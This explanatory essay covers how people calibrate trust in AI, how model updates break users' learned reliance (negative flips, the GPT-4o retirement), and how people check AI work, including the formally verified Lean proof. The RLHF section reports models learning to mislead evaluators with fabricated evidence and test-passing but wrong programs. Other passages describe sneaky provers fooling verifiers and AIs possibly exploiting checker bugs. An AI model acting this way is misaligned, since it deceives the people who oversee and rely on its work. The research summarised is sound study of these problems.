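The larger AI does better work, but it leads the worker to stop checking altogether, and the number of successful projects falls from 32 to 18. This happens only when the worker greatly overestimates the AI and the AI's work still needs checking. A worker who underestimates the AI wastes time on unnecessary checks, but in this model a larger AI never makes that worker's results worse.

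The model assumes that all projects are equally hard, that the worker never learns from the results, and that the worker is as good at catching the AI's mistakes as at doing the work alone. In reality, people and AI tend to struggle with some of the same cases. As evidence that people misjudge AI, Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them over 20 percent faster but took 19 percent longer with them. Afterwards, the developers still believed that they had saved time. The experiment supports the model's starting point, but nobody has observed the full paradox in a controlled experiment.

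### Can people learn where a system fails?

The training phase that Amershi and colleagues suggested would need to include more than ordinary practice, because many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still gave the AI the wrong problems after 60 rounds with feedback. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

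Carefully chosen examples seem to work better. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. The software described each group in a sentence, and people then practised on examples with feedback. This made them about 5 percent more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurry photos with the AI's help, but it did little for people answering questions with a language model. Participants who got the advice about when to trust the AI without the practice did worse than people who got no advice. So a specific warning at the moment of use can make people do worse if they haven't learned how to use it. General warnings that AI makes mistakes have mostly had weak effects. Judging by the "black box" result, presenting the AI less like a person may be an easier way to correct expectations.

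When an interface shows how confident the model is in each answer, users don't have to remember where the model tends to fail. In an experiment with 404 people by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), medical answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less and get more answers right. But showing confidence helps only to the extent that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 75 percent of the time and reports 75 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on realistic factual questions, models are typically more confident in a right answer than a wrong one 70 to 85 percent of the time. In its example, a model that is wrong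 25 percent of the time could cut this to 5 percent by withholding its doubtful answers, but it would also withhold more than half of its correct answers.

Developers could also make errors easier to predict. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied the *error boundary*, the line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. People working with a simulated AI learned its boundary more easily when a simple rule described it, and when the AI always failed on the wrong side of the line instead of only sometimes. Zhou and colleagues propose using people's judgements of difficulty in training, so that models become dependable on easy questions and decline more of the hard ones, but they have not tested this. It might also produce a model like model A in the maths example, which is easy to rely on but can do less, and developers compete mostly on what their models can do.

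The main objection to teaching people a system's limits is that the limits keep changing. Early language models failed at simple sums, and users quickly learned not to ask for them, but models a few generations later could do them. Qi and Wang add that people who reject an AI's advice often never find out whether it was right, so an outdated belief can last a long time. A confidence score at least changes with the model, whereas a training course has to be rewritten and taken again.

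But if an AI system has only improved, people who learned its old limits will be too cautious, and in Qi and Wang's model too much caution does less damage than too much trust. So it is worth teaching limits even if they will soon be out of date, unless a new version fails at things the old one got right. Some lessons should also outlast any one version, such as the need to give an agent the facts it can't look up.

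## What happens to users when the model behind a system is updated?

A doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital, so she can enrol them in a costly support programme when they leave. The system is 95 percent accurate, and after a year she has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a new version, which is 98 percent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting it for those patients.

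The example comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). A more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients, all on younger patients. The doctor checks its predictions for that group and catches 40 of the errors, so ten get through. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whose predictions she doesn't check. All 20 get through, twice as many as before.

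Amershi and colleagues listed this kind of inconsistency over time among the challenges to verification. It can do harm even when the user notices it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's overall accuracy from 70 to 90 percent but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60 percent. If the doctor misses the drop, they accept more wrong diagnoses. If they notice it, they may stop trusting the system altogether and lose the benefit of its improvement on other moles.

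### Counting what an update breaks

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a developer tests both versions on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 720 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 70 |

The old version is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850. Accuracy rises by five percentage points because the new version corrects 130 of the old version's errors but gets 80 cases wrong that the old version got right.

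Bansal and colleagues' *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right) = 720 / 800 = 0.9

The *negative flip rate* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version gets wrong, here 80 / 800 = 0.1. The score is the share the new version still gets right, so the rate is always one minus the score.

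Accuracy alone is a poor guide to compatibility. With 800 and 850 correct answers, the two versions could have as few as 650 correct answers in common or as many as 800, so the score could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1. Some researchers also divide the flips by all 1,000 cases, which gives a rate of 0.08 here. That rate no longer equals one minus the score, so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.

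The 80 flips don't all harm a given user equally, because the user would have checked some of those cases anyway. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if the new version is still right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. But a developer with thousands of users can't know what each of them trusts, so the compatibility score counts every flip.

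### The box-sorting game

Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates hurt users by having crowd workers play a game. Workers sorted boxes with the help of an AI called Marvin, which classified each box as defective or not. They could see a box's colour, shape and size but not its contents. Because the correct answers were random, the only thing workers could learn was Marvin's error boundary, for example that it failed on every blue square.

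A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), the same as computing every answer. To make money, workers had to learn when to trust Marvin.

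The game lasted 150 rounds. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. The error boundary stayed the same for some workers. For others it changed compatibly, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some boxes it used to get right.

Workers who received the compatible update did better than workers whose Marvin never changed. Those who received the incompatible update did worse than workers with the unchanged Marvin, even though their version was more accurate, because they had to learn a new error boundary.

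Under these rewards, an update can wipe out most of a worker's earnings until they relearn the boundary. In every 100 boxes, a worker who knows the old boundary perfectly accepts 80 correct answers and computes the other 20, earning 320 cents. Suppose the new Marvin fails on 15 boxes in 100, all of which the worker had learned to trust. Until the worker adjusts, they still compute 20 boxes that Marvin now gets right, and they accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones. They earn 260 cents and lose 240, for a net of 20. If Marvin's 15 errors instead all fall among the 20 boxes the worker was already computing, the same habits still earn 320 cents, and a worker who works out which five boxes have become safe can earn 340.

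The heavy penalty, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes work, accounts for much of this loss. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the unadjusted worker would still earn 200. But the game was easier than most jobs in one way, because workers found out immediately whether each answer was right. The doctor in the example would have to wait up to a month to see whether a patient came back.

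### Training a new version to keep what worked

Developers usually train a new version to be as accurate as possible, without regard to what the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues simulated such updates for three tasks: predicting whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default. They trained each old version on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000. The new versions were all better overall, but their compatibility scores, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple model of hospital deaths. These were drastic updates, so smaller ones may lose fewer correct answers.

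Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L_c = L + λ · D, where D = L if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong

Here L is the usual loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. On cases the old version got right, the total loss is (1 + λ)L. With λ = 4, an error on one of these cases adds five times as much loss as the same error elsewhere. With λ = 0, the old version does not affect the loss.

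As λ rises, the new version becomes more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduce accuracy much more, because training concentrates on cases the old version could already handle. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this encourages it to copy the old version's mistakes as well.

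Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight to the cases a particular user meets, such as facial moles for a doctor who specialises in them. They tested this on records of students answering questions, treating each student as a user. For ten students in one dataset, choosing the best weighting for each student improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 23 percent on average. But the results ranged from a gain of 307 percent to a loss of about 6 percent, and one student accounts for most of the average. The students were not relying on the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would make better decisions. Each user would also need a separate model, which seems impractical for a language model with a billion users.

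### Do language models break things too?

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied updates to small open language models, such as the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Companies often adapt such a model to a task by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, which they must retrain when the underlying model changes. On multiple-choice and maths tests, between 2 and 12 percent of all cases were negative flips, meaning that the old model answered correctly and the updated one did not.

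Average accuracy can stay almost the same after a model update even when many individual answers change. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of language understanding, rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 percent. But 10.3 percent of all cases went from right to wrong, or about 14 percent of the cases Llama 1 had got right. Slightly more cases went from wrong to right, which offset these losses.

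MUSCLE trains the adapter to reduce these flips. When the adapted model predicts the wrong next word or part of a word, training moves its probabilities towards the old version's. Otherwise, training moves them towards the new version's. On HellaSwag, this cut flips from 10.3 to 6.1 percent of cases and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent. A model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip, but this explains only part of the drop, since errors fell by about a quarter and flips by 41 percent. The method helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. When the new version was much better, it made little difference, and in one case flips rose slightly.

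Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that consistency between model versions matters even when both are wrong. Someone who knows that a model always leaves the last row off a table can add the row back. If an update makes the model leave out a different row, accuracy is unchanged but the workaround fails.

Training a model on people's preferences can also cause flips. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared answers before and after such training. One model had answered "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with a list of examples, but after the training it avoided a direct answer. Across four datasets and two training methods, GPT-4 Turbo judged 20 to 54 percent of the answers to be worse than before. This fell to between 16 and 32 percent when the researchers pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour only on examples where it seemed to be getting worse. The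 answers judged worse were not necessarily wrong.

### Can a developer tell which cases will flip?

If developers could predict flips, they could send the risky cases to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates within the same model family, such as Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, and in a larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. For the five ordinary updates, these were the shares of the old version's correct answers that the new version lost:

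| Test | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 25–29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, difficult science) | 29–47% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5–55% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10–25% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 10–14% |

In one GSM8K problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated the weekly income as $7,425. Qwen 3 answered $2,925, which would be the income from eight Saturday classes and only five weekday classes in the whole week.

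The highest rates in the table probably overstate the harm to users. On GPQA, the old versions were right on only about 30 percent of questions, and guessing would give 25 percent. Many of the correct answers lost in the updates must have been lucky guesses, which no user would have learned to rely on. The 55 percent rate came from a Mistral update in which the old version had solved only 449 of the MATH problems. The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on GSM8K is closer to what a user would experience. The old version was right on 1,196 problems, enough for people to trust it, and the new one failed on 31 of those.

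No single warning sign worked everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was the best warning sign. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old version got right, confidence was lower for a flipped question than for an unflipped one 82 to 85 percent of the time. But a developer usually doesn't know which questions the old version got right. Across all questions, the figure fell to 59 to 63 percent, presumably because the new version also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

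For programs and harder maths, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the new answer helped more often. Sheng and Lu's untested explanation is that a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so confidence in it captures most of what matters, while a program can look fluent throughout and fail because of one line. The best sign also varied from update to update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

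Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old version in three of the updates. Choosing those cases with a sign based on comparing the two versions caught 27 to 31 percent of the flips, about three times as many as choosing them at random. Accuracy clearly improved in only one update, by 1.8 percentage points. The gains were limited because the old version also gave wrong answers to questions the new one had got right. Even these results are optimistic, since they chose which sign to use after seeing how well each had worked. The developer would also have to keep both versions running.

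All the models in the main comparison had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They answered without an explicit reasoning phase, which Sheng and Lu switched off in the one model that had it. Today's leading models are far more accurate, which leaves less room for flips, but the study doesn't show how often flips occur in them. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the study on those models because the warning signs depend on internal values that companies don't publish.

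### The removal of GPT-4o

Flips can be counted only when there is a right answer to compare with, but people also get used to a model's tone, how it works with them and what it seems to understand. GPT-4o became the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and remained so for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the menu for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional older model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

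GPT-4o had also changed under the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Sending risky cases to a different model may therefore make the system less predictable for users, even if it reduces some errors.

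The largest study of the protest is Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. It covers 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 31 percent its style or the quality of its responses. Another 29 percent appealed to users' rights, and 28 percent to the lack of an equivalent replacement. (A post could give two reasons.)

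In 46 percent of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to be more accountable, for example by disclosing and explaining major changes. In 42 percent, they asked for continued access to the model. In about a fifth, they objected to routing and other changes to the model's behaviour. They asked for compensation or similar redress in only 1 percent.

These figures describe a protest movement and can't show how ChatGPT's users felt in general, because people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each, so a few very active people could have a large effect on the figures. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories. So far Wu has published a check of this sorting only for the reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder.

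A smaller study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), gives a clearer idea of what people had lost. Two people coded each of 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13 percent of the posts described GPT-4o as part of the user's work. Some of these users had spent a long time learning its quirks and adjusting their prompts, and one who used it as a creative partner called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27 percent of the posts described an emotional attachment, and some of these users wrote about the model as a friend who had died.

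Losing GPT-4o as a creative partner resembles what happened to the workers in the box-sorting game. In both cases, people had put effort into learning how a particular system behaved, and the update made that knowledge less useful. People can eventually come to trust a new model just as much at work, but for those who thought of GPT-4o as a particular companion, no improvement in the replacement would make up for the loss.

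### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters said that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. A clinical psychologist wrote the ten user messages in each conversation. Three OpenAI models went through every conversation five times, and an automatic tool scored each of their 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

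| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Overall, empathy did not differ significantly between the models. The newer ones were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In one conversation, a 17-year-old disclosed a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. On panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for avoiding harmful advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.6.

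Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally gave a strikingly good reply that people remembered. This explanation is speculative and fits their own data poorly, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, yet nobody campaigned to keep it. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

The test is also too far from what users experienced to prove them wrong. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but the researchers tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. Their scripted user had no history with any of the models and never reacted to the models' replies. The scoring tool is a commercial product of the first author's company, and no human raters checked its scores. Most empathy scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room to detect differences.

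The tool's definition of empathy, recognising and validating someone's feelings, is also narrower than what the protesters said they missed. A reply can acknowledge a person's grief well and still sound nothing like the model they had talked to for a year. Empathy in the clinical sense may have stayed the same while the tone changed in ways users noticed at once. Researchers could test this by showing regular users unlabelled replies from both models, in conversations that continue their own, and asking which they prefer.

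### Keeping the old version, or retiring it

Letting people keep using the old version is the simplest way to protect what they have learned about it. Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its API can choose a dated version that doesn't change. But by August 2026, according to Wu, the latest dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, and OpenAI had not released one matching the later model in ChatGPT. Wu points out that large organisations can also protect themselves through contracts, but individuals and small firms usually can't.

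Users may have protested partly because they were given no choice. Lai found that 28 percent of posts mentioning a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced", the share was 52 percent. This is only a correlation, and complaining of being forced is already close to complaining about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more or less likely to express grief or attachment, so letting users choose between versions might reduce their anger without easing their grief much.

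If the old version has to be retired, advance notice gives users time to prepare. GPT-4o's users got no notice in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026. Notice is most useful when both versions are available in the meantime. Someone who uses a model to draft contracts could then run their last 50 requests through both and look for negative flips, which are requests the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. They couldn't identify these from a published average.

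Developers can also explain what has changed. For the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example, "more errors on elderly patients" is much more useful than "now 98 percent accurate". Developers can write such a summary by running both versions on the same test cases and looking for groups in which flips are common. Bansal and colleagues suggest combining such explanations with training the model to limit new errors, so that users have less to relearn. A summary may not be enough, though, since advice about when to trust an AI has made people do worse when they had no practice in applying it. The doctor might also need to work through a few of the flipped cases.

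Developers should retire some old versions even if users want to keep them. Someone in crisis will find it hard to notice that a model has missed the signs, so the people most attached to GPT-4o may also have been the least able to judge its risks. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, so the company may have deliberately removed some of what the protesters missed. A developer that aimed only to meet users' expectations would have had to keep those qualities.

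But the replacement can also have flaws, as GPT-5-mini's advice on panic attacks shows, and a sudden withdrawal can hurt people who depend on the old version for support. A developer that retires a model on safety grounds should therefore publish how both versions perform on the risk in question, and on any risk that has increased. If the danger is serious, the developer may have to withdraw the old version at once and explain afterwards. An old version that is merely less accurate or more expensive to run can stay available for longer. Lai suggests that companies could also offer archives, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. People who used GPT-4o at work, for example, could export the instructions and examples they had built up, although they would still have to check whether the new model responds to them in the same way.

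## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

A pathologist who reviews an AI's diagnosis could usually have made it alone, and a teacher who buys aquarium tickets through an agent could have bought them at the counter. But people also use AI for work they couldn't do themselves, such as writing a program in a language they don't know or producing a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. They can still check some of this work, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a path marked through a maze. However, the AI has to produce something they can check, and a common way of training AI can make its output harder to check.

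### Why training on approval can make errors more convincing

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. The ratings are only a proxy for correctness, because people can only reward what looks correct to them. If they overlook some kind of error, they rate an answer containing it as highly as a correct one. If invented statistics impress them, training makes the model more likely to invent them.

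Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to make a model deceptive. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests.

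| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely changed. People spent slightly longer on the programs than before and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

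After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and their made-up evidence was more believable. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read. Some passed all of the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas earlier wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the new program looked better to the reviewer even though it passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the old one.

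The experiment's design partly explains the result for programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train the model on. They had noticed that participants relied on two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A model trained this way will learn to pass simple tests and not much else. The results for passages come from a setup closer to ordinary practice.

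When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. These models were small and are now old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. But the same pressure exists wherever hurried people's approval is part of the reward. Developers may not notice, because the same errors can mislead them when they check a few answers themselves.

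### Training a model to be checkable

Rewarding correctness can also make a model's solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded only the right final answer. The solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than with solutions from before the training.

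These solutions lacked *legibility*, meaning how easily a reader can follow and check an AI's reasoning or solution. To restore it, Kirchner and colleagues used a *prover-verifier game* between two language models. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, about a thousandth of the prover's size in one of the main experiments, scores how likely each one is to be correct. They hoped that a solution clear enough for a small model to check would also be clear enough for a person with little time.

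The prover has two roles, depending on its instructions. The *helpful prover* has to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the *sneaky prover* has to write incorrect ones that convince it. The sneaky prover's solutions show the verifier errors that it would otherwise miss. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
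2. They train the prover against this verifier on a separate set of problems, assigning it one of the two roles at random.
3. They put some of the new prover's solutions into the verifier's training mixture. Both models then start the next round from their original settings.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem. A solution with an above-average score earns V′ if it fits the prover's role and −V′ if it does not. Any other solution earns −1. For example, the helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, so it earns 0.5 for a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average and −0.5 for a wrong one with the same score. A correct solution that scores below average still earns −1.

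Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Its early attempts often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that did not match the wording of the problem. The helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors with little time judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. This surprised the researchers because the training had used no human judgements of clarity.

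Training became unstable when the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about work that people could not do themselves, for two reasons. The contractors could presumably have solved the school maths problems with more time, so they lacked time rather than ability. The training also required problems with known answers, which are not available when nobody can do the work.

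Contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on, although Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the study had design flaws. Unlike the verifier, the contractors had not practised on each round's tricks. People may need similar practice before they can rely on a solution's clarity as a sign that it is correct.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) put the two models' accuracies at about 60 and 80 percent, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

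In February 2026, Kim and Lee proposed avoiding the tax by training separate models to solve and to explain. They first train a *solver* only to get the right answer, then leave it unchanged. A *translator* then learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version argues for wrong answers. It receives the right answer in advance so that it can avoid it.

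| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison may be unfair to the ordinary game, though. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in their version of that game, the model could not reason before writing its solution, which could account for much of the gap.

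They did not test the translations on people. They report that translation generally made the text shorter and more structured, but a wrong solution can also be short and well structured, and this solver was wrong 43 percent of the time. The translator's reward discourages it from making wrong solutions especially convincing to the verifier. Only a trial with people could show whether translation makes wrong solutions easier or harder for them to reject.

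The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, so its argument may differ from the solver's. As with the path through the maze, this does no harm if the reader can verify the new argument.

### A proof that nobody reads

Mathematicians can avoid having to check work themselves by having a program do it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. At ten seconds per line, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read it.

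People do not have to check a formal proof themselves, because a program can do it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking and accepts a step only if the rules allow it. It applies the same rules to every step, however persuasive the argument seems.

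People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, written ζ, and the places where it equals zero. Its formal statement takes up a single line, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

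Experts have to read this line and the definitions behind it. They need to know, for instance, that the zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers, which the hypothesis excludes, and that it has no value at 1, though Lean has to assign it one. The statement belongs to Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics with over 700 contributors. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody had worded it to suit the proof.

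The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The certificate covers four ways in which the proof could have failed:

| What could have been wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement in Mathlib |
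| The files do not compile into a complete proof | Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof |
| The files prove some other theorem | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| A checker accepts an invalid step | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, examined the exported proof |

The checkers worked on an exported copy containing only the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

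Individual mathematicians published more detailed checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. An altered file could have changed what ζ meant without changing the one-line statement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes his checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files, passed every one through Lean's kernel again, and had a separately written checker examine the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. He also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, because an extra axiom could have assumed what the proof was supposed to establish.

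The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein and Sutherland also checked the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

Both of them ran their checks with Claude Code, but the verdict came from the checking programs, which anyone with a large enough computer can run again. Relying on Claude's opinion would have been worrying, because Claude had helped to write the proof and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Sutherland's fastest check took under four minutes on a powerful machine.

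### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious bugs over many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people then worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being told to, but thought the checkers needed to be safe against it.

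Using several independent checkers helps, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner went further by creating *con-leche*, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. It was one of two such checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Its correctness proof is a much stronger guarantee than a language model can give as a verifier. Kirchner and colleagues made their verifier harder to fool, but could not test it against every possible trick.

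Reliable checking also made it safe to rewrite the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Nobody had to judge whether they had shortened it faithfully, because the theorem statements were the same and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the new proof after a five-hour run.

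Even so, knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version has 265 pages and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not fully prove. Mathematicians can build on the result before they understand the argument, but someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem will have to wait for an explanation that people can follow.

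### Checking the statement can be the hard part

The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because its statement is short, old and well understood. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a statement can go wrong. It defines a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

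People would discover this mistake quickly, because the kernel should reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited a, b and c to odd numbers, the theorem would be easy to prove, since the sum of two odd numbers is even. The kernel would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it was not Fermat's theorem.

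Some formal statements are too long to read easily. The Xena blog mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. For a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the trickiest definitions.

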